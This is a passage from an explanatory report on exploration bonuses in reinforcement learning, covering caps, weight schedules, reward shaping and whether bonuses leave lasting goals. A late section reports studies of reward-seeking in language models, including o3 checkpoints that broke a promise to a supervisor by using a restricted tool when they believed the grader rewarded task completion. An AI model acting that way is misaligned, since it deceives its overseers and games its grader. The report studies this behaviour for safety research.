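A bonus that spikes when the agent enters new territory, as LPM's did in Montezuma's Revenge, may do little harm if it stays small relative to the task reward. Designers can cap the bonus, lower its weight on a schedule, or rely on the task reward to outweigh it.

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models trained on problems with checkable answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, the model writes out a solution to a maths problem, and a program rewards it according to whether the final answer is right. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that developers commonly set the discount factor to 1 here because every answer ends. The main worry is therefore that the model will favour strange answers over correct ones, or keep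 varying its method after finding one that works, rather than that it will forever postpone a distant reward.

### A cap on the bonus

*CDE* measures novelty by how unlikely the model itself found its answer. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words), the bonus before any cap is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token)

where π(token) is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. This is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity, so the paper calls it a perplexity bonus. The model's total reward is

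r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the task reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and ω is the bonus weight. The experiments used κ = 3 and α = 1, so the bonus before weighting cannot exceed a third of the task reward.

Take a weight of 1. If the model gave its tokens a typical probability of 60% (their geometric mean), B is about 0.51. The cap cuts this to 0.33, so a correct answer earns 1.33. A wrong answer with a typical probability of 90% has a B of about 0.11, which is below the cap, and earns −0.89. The four combinations are:

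| | Typical probability 90% | Typical probability 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.67 |

The bonus favours unusual correct answers over familiar ones and penalises mistakes most when the model was confident. But wrong answers earn at most −0.67 and correct ones at least 1, so the model cannot gain by giving up accuracy for novelty. Once the typical probability falls below about 72%, the cap removes any further reward for more unusual answers.

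### Four schedules for the weight

*CDE* then tested whether the weight needs to fall. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, for 300 steps with four weight schedules. The table gives the average score on four maths benchmarks and the share of problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Bonus weight | Average score | AIME 2024, best of 16 |
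|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 41.9 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 39.0 |
| Linear decay | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| Cosine decay | 49.7 | 44.9 |
| Staircase decay | 50.6 | 48.5 |

The staircase schedule keeps the weight high early and then drops it abruptly. *CDE* concludes that decay is necessary, and that linear and cosine decay perform worse because they weaken exploration too soon.

The constant bonus gave the same average score as no bonus, but only because gains and losses cancelled out. It lowered the score on MATH, the easiest of the four benchmarks, from 87.3 to 85.1 and raised the scores on two harder ones. So even a capped bonus can reduce accuracy if it never ends.

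With a constant weight, the randomness of the model's choices kept fluctuating. The formula for the bonus may explain this. A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent collects it, but a model can raise a perplexity bonus by becoming less sure of what to write. Averaged over the model's own answers, B roughly measures how random its choices are, so a permanent bonus keeps rewarding the model for staying uncertain.

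The ablation table in *CDE* gives one score per schedule and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how many runs a fair comparison needs, using eight standard algorithms on 14 simple environments. Depending on how they combined the scores, they needed up to 100 runs of each algorithm on each environment before the usual confidence intervals were reliable. Results may vary less between runs for language models, but the 0.9-point gap between cosine and staircase could easily be noise. The 2.4-point gap between staircase and constant is less likely to be noise.

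### A bonus that fell by itself

*CDE* also tested a bonus that needed no schedule. It used PPO, an algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The researchers gave the critic several output heads, each making its own prediction, and in the larger versions trained each head on a different random half of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions.

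The average disagreement fell steadily during training while the weight stayed constant. The heads also disagreed less about training questions than about questions from two other datasets, one of them on different subjects. The bonus shrank where the model had experience, as the optimists would predict. It would presumably grow again if the developers switched to new material.

With 16 heads, the average score was 48.6, compared with 46.5 for PPO alone. But the disagreement bonus was also capped at a third of the advantage, which is the amount by which an answer does better or worse than expected. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bonus would have stayed harmless without the cap.

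### When every answer earns the same task reward

A further complication with the perplexity bonus is that training rescales the total reward before using it. The schedule experiments used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes eight answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

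Suppose seven of the eight answers get a bonus of 0.1 and one correct answer gets 0.2. If four answers are right and four are wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 1, and the extra 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the advantage. If all eight are right, the rewards differ only in the bonus, so the standard deviation is 0.033, and dividing by it turns the same 0.1 into an advantage gap of 3.

Lowering the weight does nothing to close that gap, because it shrinks the bonus and the standard deviation together:

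| Bonus weight | Extra advantage, four of eight right | Extra advantage, all eight right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

(GRPO adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only when the bonus is almost zero.)

The cap does not help either, because it limits the bonus before the division. A task reward can outweigh a bonus only where the reward differs between options, and here all eight answers receive the same reward.

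A strong push towards something different may be what the model needs when all eight answers are wrong, but when all eight are right, it favours unfamiliar solutions over familiar ones that already work. Groups with eight right answers should become more common as the model improves. On the formulas in *CDE*, a bonus with a small weight could therefore have more influence on training late on than at the start. This may partly explain why the staircase did best, though the paper does not give this explanation.

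*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by adding its bonus after the division. If all the answers are right, only the bonus still distinguishes them, but halving its weight now halves its effect.

### Filtering a count-based bonus

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses all of these controls at once. Its method, MERCI, estimates how often the model has produced similar text. Each time a passage comes up, a separate network trains to predict a fresh list of 20 coin flips, scored as 1 or −1. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is their average so far. After n visits, the expected square of that average is 1/n, so MERCI can estimate the visit count from the network's predictions.

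MERCI then discards most of the bonus. In maths problems, it keeps only the highest 30% of token bonuses in each answer, and of these only the ones for consecutive tokens. It also removes bonuses for text unrelated to solving the problem, such as pointless repetition, unneeded code and rare characters that the model writes only because they earn a bonus.

Zhang and colleagues combine the remaining bonuses by taking the square root of the summed variances, because independent errors partly cancel. If each of 900 tokens has an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1, the total is 30. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 900, making long answers look far more worth exploring than they are.

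MERCI standardises the bonus within each group of eight answers, sets negative values to zero, multiplies by a weight and adds the result to the advantage. It caps the bonus at half the advantage's absolute value. If half the answers in a group are correct, correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. With the maximum weight of 0.4, a very unusual answer might gain 0.8 without the cap. The cap limits that gain to 0.5, so a correct answer ends up with 1.5 instead of 1.8, and a wrong one with −0.5 instead of −0.2.

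If all eight answers earn the same task reward, every advantage is zero, so half the advantage is also zero and MERCI's bonus has no effect. The perplexity bonus, by contrast, alone determines which of those answers are favored. MERCI therefore protects working solutions but doesn't help with questions on which every attempt fails.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with and without parts of the filter:

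| Method | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| Full MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| MERCI without the first two filters | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| MERCI without the irrelevant-text filter | 38.9 | 63.8 |

Without the filter for irrelevant text, the model performed worse with the bonus than with no bonus. The cap and the falling weight were still in place, so they were apparently not enough to make the bonus harmless. The designers also had to know which kinds of novelty were worthless in a maths problem, and that knowledge would not carry over to every task, because code that is irrelevant in a maths answer can be essential in a programming one.

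### Bonuses that rescaling keeps alive

Standardising MERCI's count-based bonus keeps it from fading, much as dividing by a recent average can for RND's bonus. If every bonus in a group falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, so do the group's mean and standard deviation, and the standardised bonus stays the same. The first filter has a similar effect because it keeps the top 30% of tokens, however small their bonuses have become.

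MERCI's bonus can fade only through its weight, which rises for ten steps and then follows a cosine curve down to 10% of its maximum at step 200. But the GRPO runs on maths lasted only 120 steps. The formula puts the weight at 44% of its maximum at that point, so these runs ended with a substantial bonus still in place.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short stories. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on criteria such as plot and originality. The task reward was the share of comparisons a story won. An optional bonus rewarded stories whose internal representation in the model was unusual compared with the others in the batch.

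This bonus doesn't depend on what the model wrote in earlier batches, even if it wrote the same sort of story a thousand times. The researchers also standardised the bonus within each batch and gave it a weight of 0.1, and they don't mention any decay. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.1 from the first step to the last, unless all the stories in a batch look equally unusual.

If the judge ranks eight stories consistently from best to worst, their win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.33. The bonus then varies between stories a little under a third as much as the task reward does. When different criteria favour different stories, the combined win rates are closer together, so the bonus has relatively more influence.

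The results were mixed. The first two columns show how often a judge preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's, and the last column gives a score out of 100 on another writing benchmark. The "usefulness" bonus rewards a story for helping the model predict the other stories.

| Training | Creative Writing V3 | FictionBench | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 69.3% | 73.9% | 80.9 |
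| Novelty bonus | 48.9% | 60.0% | 82.2 |
| Novelty and usefulness bonuses | 51.1% | 66.0% | 82.3 |

Adding the novelty bonus eliminated the advantage over the original model on one benchmark and reduced it on another, but slightly improved results on the third. Motwani and colleagues did not test a bonus that faded, so the losses might come from the kind of novelty they rewarded and not from keeping the bonus in place.

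Hu and colleagues provide evidence that a lasting bonus can help. They give a solution a bonus only if it is correct and differs from recent correct solutions to the same problem. They compare it with the other answers in its group and the last six correct ones, so an old method can count as new again if the model hasn't used it for a while. The bonus stayed active at a constant weight throughout 250 steps of training.

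They tried four weights on a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Bonus weight | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

A weight of 1 gave the best results on both measures, even though the bonus never faded. A weight of 5 did much worse than no bonus. When half the answers in a group are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of 1. If its novelty is 0.4, the bonus adds 0.4 at a weight of 1 and 2 at a weight of 5, so at the higher weight novelty would affect training more than correctness. Giving the bonus only to correct answers stops the model from getting it for wrong ones, but the weight still has to be set well.

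### What a wrong weight costs

With a count-based bonus, the cost of a wrong weight is easy to calculate. Suppose the bonus is β/√n and the task reward is R. The bonus for a state stays larger than the task reward until

n = (β/R)²

With β = 5 and R = 1, that takes 25 visits to each state, or 2,500 steps in a small world of 100 states. With β = 50, it takes 250,000 steps. Setting the weight ten times too high therefore makes the distraction last a hundred times longer, while setting it ten times too low ends exploration a hundred times sooner, perhaps before the agent has found anything.

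Researchers met this problem in Atari games well before they trained language models this way. In 2022, Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, compared RND with training on task reward alone across 61 games, using the single bonus weight that worked best overall. The probability that RND did better was 0.49. They cite an earlier benchmark by Taïga and colleagues, in which bonuses also did not consistently beat simple random exploration across Atari games.

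Results varied widely around the average. RND greatly improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt it in James Bond, where task reward is easy to find. Chen and colleagues reproduced the distraction in a small maze with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Dots appeared at random places in the corridor in every episode, so the agent kept receiving the RND bonus there, and it did worse than an agent trained on task reward alone.

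Tuning the bonus weight for each game produced no simple rule. When the researchers made the bonus about as large as the task reward, RND improved substantially in James Bond but got worse in Yars' Revenge. In James Bond, a high weight worked better than a low one, although researchers regard it as a game that needs little exploration.

### Letting the algorithm choose the weight

Chen and colleagues proposed a method called EIPO, which adjusts the weight during training. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and a second, mixed policy on

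(1 + α)e + i

where e is the task reward, i the bonus after its initial scaling, and α a number that EIPO keeps updating. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α goes up and the bonus matters less. If it earns more, α goes down. At α = 9, for example, the task reward counts ten times as much as it does at α = 0. The aim is a bonus that never costs the agent any task reward.

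EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating task reward alone, compared with RND's 0.49. In most games α rose during training, so the bonus lost influence. RND with a linearly decreasing bonus weight also did better than ordinary RND. But EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating that version, and in some games α fell, which gave the bonus more influence towards the end. In Carnival, one of these games, the score jumped late in training as α fell, so a schedule that always lowers the bonus weight would have moved it in the wrong direction.

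With EIPO, the designer still has to set the starting value of α and how fast it changes. When Chen and colleagues kept the same settings but switched from RND to another bonus, ICM, the gains were less consistent. EIPO also depends on the agent already being able to find task reward. If neither policy has earned any, there is no difference between them to correct, so α does not change.

### Who keeps the bonus small

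Among these methods, only the disagreement between critics shrank without a designer's intervention. In the others, the bonus stayed subordinate to the task reward because a designer chose a weight, cap, schedule or filter that suited the task, or built an algorithm to choose the weight. The optimists are right that designers can keep a bonus small, but this depends mostly on the designers and their tools, since the raw bonus is often not guaranteed to stay small.

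Good tuning usually takes repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues say that searching extensively over weights is common practice, and Hu and colleagues could tell that a weight of 5 was too high because they had benchmarks to check it against. A developer who can afford only one training run, or whose task has no reliable score, would have to guess. Annealing the bonus to zero is the safest guess, but it cannot undo habits the agent has already learned from the bonus, and Carnival shows that an agent may still need to explore late in training.

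A cap set as a fraction of the task reward adjusts to the task's scale, but it removes the bonus wherever the task reward is 0. It works in *CDE* because every answer earns either 1 or −1, so a cap of a third of the reward's magnitude always leaves room for a bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, almost every step earns a task reward of 0. Applied step by step, the same formula would hold the bonus at 0 until the agent picked up the key, so the bonus could not help the agent find it.

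## Whether a bonus used in training leaves a lasting habit or goal

Setting the bonus weight to zero removes the bonus from future rewards, but it does not undo what the agent has already learned from it. The agent's estimates of how good each state is may still include old bonuses. It may have settled on a different way of doing the task than it would have found without a bonus. It may also have learned to pursue novelty as a goal in itself. This last effect would matter most, because the agent would keep pursuing that goal in situations that nobody tested.

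### Old bonuses in the agent's estimates

Many agents choose actions by their estimated value, which is the total discounted reward the agent expects to follow. After each step, the learning algorithm moves the estimate a little towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

Here 0.1 is the learning rate, and the next estimate is the value of the best action in the state the agent has reached. If the reward includes a bonus, the estimate does too, and it doesn't show how much of its value came from the task.

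Suppose bonuses have raised an agent's value estimate for entering an empty storeroom to 1, and the designer then sets the bonus to zero. Entering the storeroom ends the episode. The agent could instead walk to a task reward of 1 that is 100 steps away, which is worth about 0.366 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Each visit to the storeroom now lowers the estimate by 10%, so the agent goes there ten more times before it turns to the task.

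The agent can get stuck for much longer between two connected rooms. Suppose the estimates for stepping from A to B and from B back to A have both reached 1. Stepping into B now gives no reward, but the agent still expects 1 from stepping back, so the estimate moves towards 0.99 instead of 0 and falls by only about 0.1% per visit. The agent makes nearly a thousand round trips before it leaves. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, warn that bonuses lingering in value estimates can make agents oscillate between neighbouring states in this way.

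An agent that has stopped learning cannot correct its estimates. Morere and Ramos tested this in Cliff Walking, a grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 each time it falls off a cliff. Their bonus was 0 the first time the agent tried an action in a state and −1 for every repeat. After 30 episodes, they switched the bonus off and stopped all learning. Performance collapsed for agents that had learned from the sum of task reward and bonus.

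Other agents kept two estimates for every action, Q for task reward and U for the bonus, and chose the action with the highest

Q + κU

where κ is the bonus weight. These agents maintained their performance. Setting κ to zero removes the bonus from the agent's choices immediately, because Q never included it.

The gap was also large in Taxi, where the agent drives a passenger across a small grid. Morere and Ramos ended exploration once an agent had passed five test episodes in a row. After that, agents with separate estimates averaged 0.08 and agents with combined estimates averaged −33.26. Each wrong pick-up or drop-off subtracts 0.1 from the score, so a score that low requires more than 330 of them in an episode.

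This bonus probably exaggerates the problem. Its penalty for repeats never fades, so the combined estimates still included a lot of it when exploration ended. A 1/√n bonus that had nearly vanished by then should leave less behind. Old estimates also draw the agent back to particular places that have become familiar, so the remaining effect is not a preference for novelty.

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) trained two policies. The exploring policy collected the data and received the task reward plus a bonus. The researchers tested the exploiting policy, which trained on the same data but received only the task reward.

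One test was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and has to keep choosing "right" to reach a reward in the far corner. On a 10 × 10 grid, two of the three kinds of exploiting policy came close to the best possible score for almost every bonus weight from 0.01 to 100. In another run, the exploring policy received only the bonus and never scored well, but the exploiting policy still learned to solve the task from the exploring policy's data.

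However, the data one policy collects may not contain what another needs in order to learn. In a corridor where the agent had to stop at a goal and stay there, one kind of exploiting policy scored below zero on average in all six versions when the explorer used a count-based bonus, which is worse than the zero an agent would have scored by only moving left. Schäfer and colleagues made training steadier by penalising the two policies for diverging. But if that penalty applies to the exploiting policy, it also pulls that policy towards behaviour that the bonus shaped.

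### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers can also build extra rewards that cannot change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how in 1999, with a method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take a world with two states, a hall with potential 0 and a study with potential 1, and let γ = 0.99. Entering the study pays 0.99 and leaving it pays −1. Each step spent in the study pays 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and each step in the hall pays nothing. For an agent that starts in the hall, the discounted totals are:

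| What the agent does | Total extra reward |
|---|---|
| Stays in the hall for ever | 0 |
| Enters the study and leaves at once | 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0 |
| Enters the study and stays for ever | 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 0 |

In general, the potentials of all the later states cancel, and the total is −Φ(start) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking. An ordinary bonus of 1 for each step spent in the study would be worth 99 to an agent that stayed there permanently, which could easily outweigh the task reward.

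The extra reward can still encourage exploration, because a learning agent receives 0.99 for entering the study before it discovers the deductions.

Novelty does not fit this formula directly, because the potential depends only on the state, while novelty depends on everything the agent has done before. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) tests Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a method that extends the guarantee to any exploration bonus.

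A later deduction can cancel a history-dependent bonus. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 receives 0.5 for entering a new room and loses 0.5/0.99¹⁰, or about 0.553, ten steps later. Discounted over those ten steps, the deduction is worth exactly 0.5, so the bonus and deduction together add nothing to the value of any policy. If the episode ends before the ten steps are up, the scheme has to cancel the bonus at the end, or the agent could keep it by finishing early.

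### A proof that fails

*Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) claims in an appendix to prove that a much simpler condition is enough to leave the set of best policies unchanged. It requires only that the bonus depend on the state and not on the action. If this were true, an ordinary bonus for being in the study would be harmless.

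The proof correctly starts by splitting a policy's value under the combined reward into its task value and its bonus value, so the gap in value between two policies is the gap in task value plus the gap in bonus value. The mistake is to conclude that the bonus value cannot affect the ranking of policies because it depends only on which states a policy visits. Different policies visit different states, so their bonus values can differ.

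A bonus that depends only on the state can still change which action is best. For example, an agent can go left for a task reward of 1 or right for a bonus of 2, and then the episode ends. Going left maximizes the task reward, but going right maximizes the combined reward.

The appendix then describes an example that contradicts the proof. Six states are in a row, with a bonus of 1 in each of the first three and a task reward of 10 plus a bonus of 1 in the last, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the end collects about 13, while one that moves back and forth among the first three states forever collects 100. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that an agent could become trapped there and suggest lowering the bonus over time.

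The 1999 theorem that the paper cites requires the extra reward to have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and a plain bonus for being in a state does not have that form. A weaker claim in the paper's main text still holds. If the bonus weight falls to zero, the combined reward equals the task reward, so the best policies are again the best ones for the task. This does not guarantee that training has found one of them.

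### How differently agents behave on small maps

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured what agents actually learn in training. They call the effects of exploration bonuses on behaviour "largely unknown", partly because researchers often test bonuses on tasks that agents cannot learn without one, and so have no behaviour learned without a bonus to compare with.

They used five maps from MiniGrid, the collection of small grid worlds:

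- Empty-16x16, a bare room with a goal in one corner.
- FourRooms, where the agent and the goal start in random places.
- RedBlueDoors-8x8, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one.
- DoorKey-8x8, where it has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal.
- DoorKey-16x16, a larger version of the same task.

The agent received a task reward only when it succeeded, and the reward was larger if it succeeded quickly. The researchers tested a 1/√n count-based bonus, the prediction-error bonus ICM, and a "max entropy" bonus for choosing actions more randomly. They trained agents ten times on every map with each bonus, with a GRM version of each bonus, and with no bonus.

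The bonuses often helped. On DoorKey-8x8, agents with no bonus failed to learn the task in two runs out of ten, while those with the count-based bonus or ICM learned it in every run. On the larger DoorKey map, only the count-based agents succeeded, in four runs out of ten without GRM and six with it. But on FourRooms, every bonus except the GRM version of max entropy lowered the average reward. The count-based agents also tended to stray more from the direct route, even late in training.

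Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared the finished agents' behaviour by running them for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts per map and recording how often they stood on each tile. They then calculated each agent's divergence from the no-bonus agent by adding up the differences across all the tiles. The divergence is 0 if two agents divided their time between the tiles in the same way and 2 if they had no tile in common. Half the divergence is the share of time spent in different places, so a divergence of 0.5 means a quarter of the time.

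| Map | Count-based | Count-based with GRM | Max entropy | Max entropy with GRM | ICM | ICM with GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8x8 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Empty | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

(The table leaves out DoorKey-16x16, where most agents learned too little to compare.)

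Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that bonuses change the final policy "by a fair margin". With plain bonuses, divergences ranged from 0.27 to 0.99 and averaged 0.59. With GRM, which should leave the best policy unchanged, they ranged from 0.32 to 0.79 and averaged 0.60. GRM reduced the divergence in only five of the twelve comparisons.

The paper does not report how far two no-bonus agents diverge, so we cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the bonus. The divergence between no-bonus agents could be large. If two no-bonus runs in ten fail, as they did on DoorKey-8x8 and RedBlueDoors, then 16 of the 45 possible pairs contain one successful run and one failed run. Even two successful agents can differ a lot. In the empty room, one agent can go right and then down while another goes down and then right. They would share almost no tiles, though both paths take the same number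 of moves.

The bonus weights also suggest that chance played a large part. The researchers tuned the weight separately for each bonus and map. On RedBlueDoors, the count-based bonus had a weight of 1 and the lowest divergence, 0.50. ICM and max entropy had weights of one millionth, and their divergences were 0.77 and 0.99. A bonus that small probably didn't change the agent's behaviour more than one with a weight of 1. The small bonus could have had some influence before the agent found any task reward, because it was then the only reward.

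Villalobos-Arias and colleagues attribute the GRM agents' divergence to short training, but their paper variously gives the length of training as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames. Its settings (16 copies of the game, 128 frames per round and 1,000 rounds) multiply to about 2 million.

They also never continued training after removing the bonus, so the results cannot show whether any differences would have disappeared if training had continued without it.

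### From a habit to a goal

AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent trained with a reward does not necessarily come to want that reward. For example, people who have never taken an addictive drug can foresee what it would do to them and avoid it. If people inevitably came to pursue whatever their brains reward most, everyone would become an addict. Theorems prove that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the agent keeps trying everything, and a real agent has some control over what it tries.

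Critics reply that human brains contain much more than a reward-learning system, so human behaviour is weak evidence about AI. But the argument does show why exploration might continue after the bonus ends. The bonus may only have strengthened a routine such as "if there is a closed door, open it", which can continue without the bonus. If the agent's goal is instead the bonus itself, it has no reason to keep exploring once it knows that the bonus has ended.

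What an agent can learn also depends on what it can observe. The training program keeps the visit counts, and the agent usually does not see them. In the MiniGrid experiments, agents saw only a patch of seven by seven tiles, and the paper describes no memory in their networks. Such an agent has almost no way to tell its first visit from its thousandth. It can learn to seek out closed doors or a particular corner, but it can hardly learn to seek out novelty in general, which an agent with a long memory could learn to do.

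How long would a door-opening habit last after the bonus ended? Suppose the agent opens an unfamiliar door with probability p. Under the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, each encounter with such a door changes the log-odds of opening it, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an average of

η p(1 − p)d

where η is the step size and d is how much more reward the agent gets from opening the door than from walking past. While the bonus is large, d is positive and p rises towards 1. Now suppose the bonus ends and opening a door wastes time worth 0.02 of task reward, so d = −0.02. With η = 0.1, the habit weakens slowly:

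| Chance of opening the door when the bonus ends | Encounters needed to bring it down to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6,600 |
| 99% | 54,000 |
| 99.9% | 506,000 |

A stronger habit takes longer to correct because the agent rarely walks past a door and so rarely learns that this is better. If the agent meets no unfamiliar doors after the bonus ends, p does not change. Real training could correct the habit much faster because many algorithms rescale their updates. What a neural network learns in other situations can also strengthen or weaken the habit.

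Agents have acquired unintended goals in other experiments. In a well-known one by Langosco and colleagues (2022), an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin (described in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the coin stays there.

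An exploration bonus could cause a similar confusion. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. Designers do this deliberately when they add an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for novelty that they want only because it helps with the task. The agent cannot tell from the combined reward which part is the means.

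Brown and Young's maze agents show that a learned preference can outlast its reward, but those agents had learned to seek objects. A preference for novelty might be harder to learn, or agents might lose it more easily.

### Models that follow the grader

The best recent evidence on how reinforcement learning affects a model's motives comes from studies of reward-seeking in language models. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the program or model that scores its answers. None of these studies tested exploration bonuses.

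Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model whose goal is to please its grader and a model whose goal is to help its user usually behave the same way. To tell the two goals apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on made-up documents in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style that graders reward in its documents, the model is following the grader.

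The test used three features of code, including whether the model used single or double quotation marks. Each set of beliefs used about 4,600 documents per party. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference changed comparatively little.

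The change also affected honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, reports how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
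|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The method cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another reason, such as avoiding modification. The result also may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect.

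These results make it more plausible that a bonus could leave a lasting goal, because they show that training can gradually change what a model responds to and that ordinary tests may miss the change. But a reward-seeking model should stop seeking novelty if it learns that the bonus has ended, just as the late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If reinforcement learning mainly produces reward-seekers, a lasting goal of seeking novelty becomes less likely, although designers would still have to deal with the reward-seeking.

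The motives that training favours may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what earns reward helps in every environment, while a habit such as running to the right helps in only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, studies more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a formal way to measure the training pressures behind such changes and tests it on several training set-ups.

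The argument about varied training could apply to novelty too. A bonus in a single game might teach an agent only to open that game's doors. If designers gave a bonus in a thousand different environments, seeking novelty would earn reward in all of them, and training might favour it as a general strategy. This is not established, since the mathematical model covers reward-seeking, not novelty-seeking. Training could also select other motives, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

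### How to test for a lasting taste for novelty

A direct test would train agents with a bonus, remove it, and see whether they give up task reward for novelty in a new setting. None of the experiments described here does all of this. Morere and Ramos removed the bonus but tested their agents in the same world. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared final behaviour while the bonus was still in place. Parisi and colleagues came close. Some of their agents trained only on a bonus and kept exploring in new environments, so the habit carried over, but they did not have to give up a reward they could already see.

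The experiment could use mazes that agents can learn without a bonus. One group would train on task reward alone. Another would start with a bonus that fell to zero halfway through training, then keep training until it performed as well as the first group. The researchers would then stop all learning and put both groups in a maze with unfamiliar rooms and objects, so that old value estimates for particular places could not explain any difference between the groups.

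In the new maze, the agent would see a coin at the end of one corridor and a closed door in another. If the coin lost 1% of its value at every step, a 10-step detour through the door would reduce its value by about 10%, and a 50-step detour by about 39%. The longest detour an agent accepted would measure how much it valued seeing what was behind the door. If agents trained with a bonus accepted longer detours than agents trained without one, the bonus would have left a lasting preference.

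The agents would need enough memory to know where they had been. During training, treasure should be no more common in new places than in familiar ones. Otherwise, an agent might open the door because it is a sensible place to look for treasure, not because the agent has a taste for novelty. The researchers should also compare no-bonus agents with one another to see how much behaviour varies by chance.

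A similar test would work for language models. Researchers could train a model on maths problems with a novelty bonus, remove the bonus, and then give the model a new kind of problem that a standard method solves reliably. They would then check whether it chose an unusual method even when that made a correct answer less likely. Højmark and colleagues' method could help explain why. One copy of the model would learn from documents that graders prefer standard methods, and another would learn that they prefer unusual ones. If the model was seeking reward, the two copies would choose differently, but if it valued novelty for its own sake, both would favour the unusual method.

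## What happens in open worlds

An agent with a permanent novelty bonus would soon run out of new states to explore in a small maze, but in an open world it could always reach more, so the bonus would keep driving it to explore. NetHack, a dungeon game, generates new levels for each game. Crafter, a simplified 2D game in the style of Minecraft, generates a new map for each episode, and Craftax builds on both.

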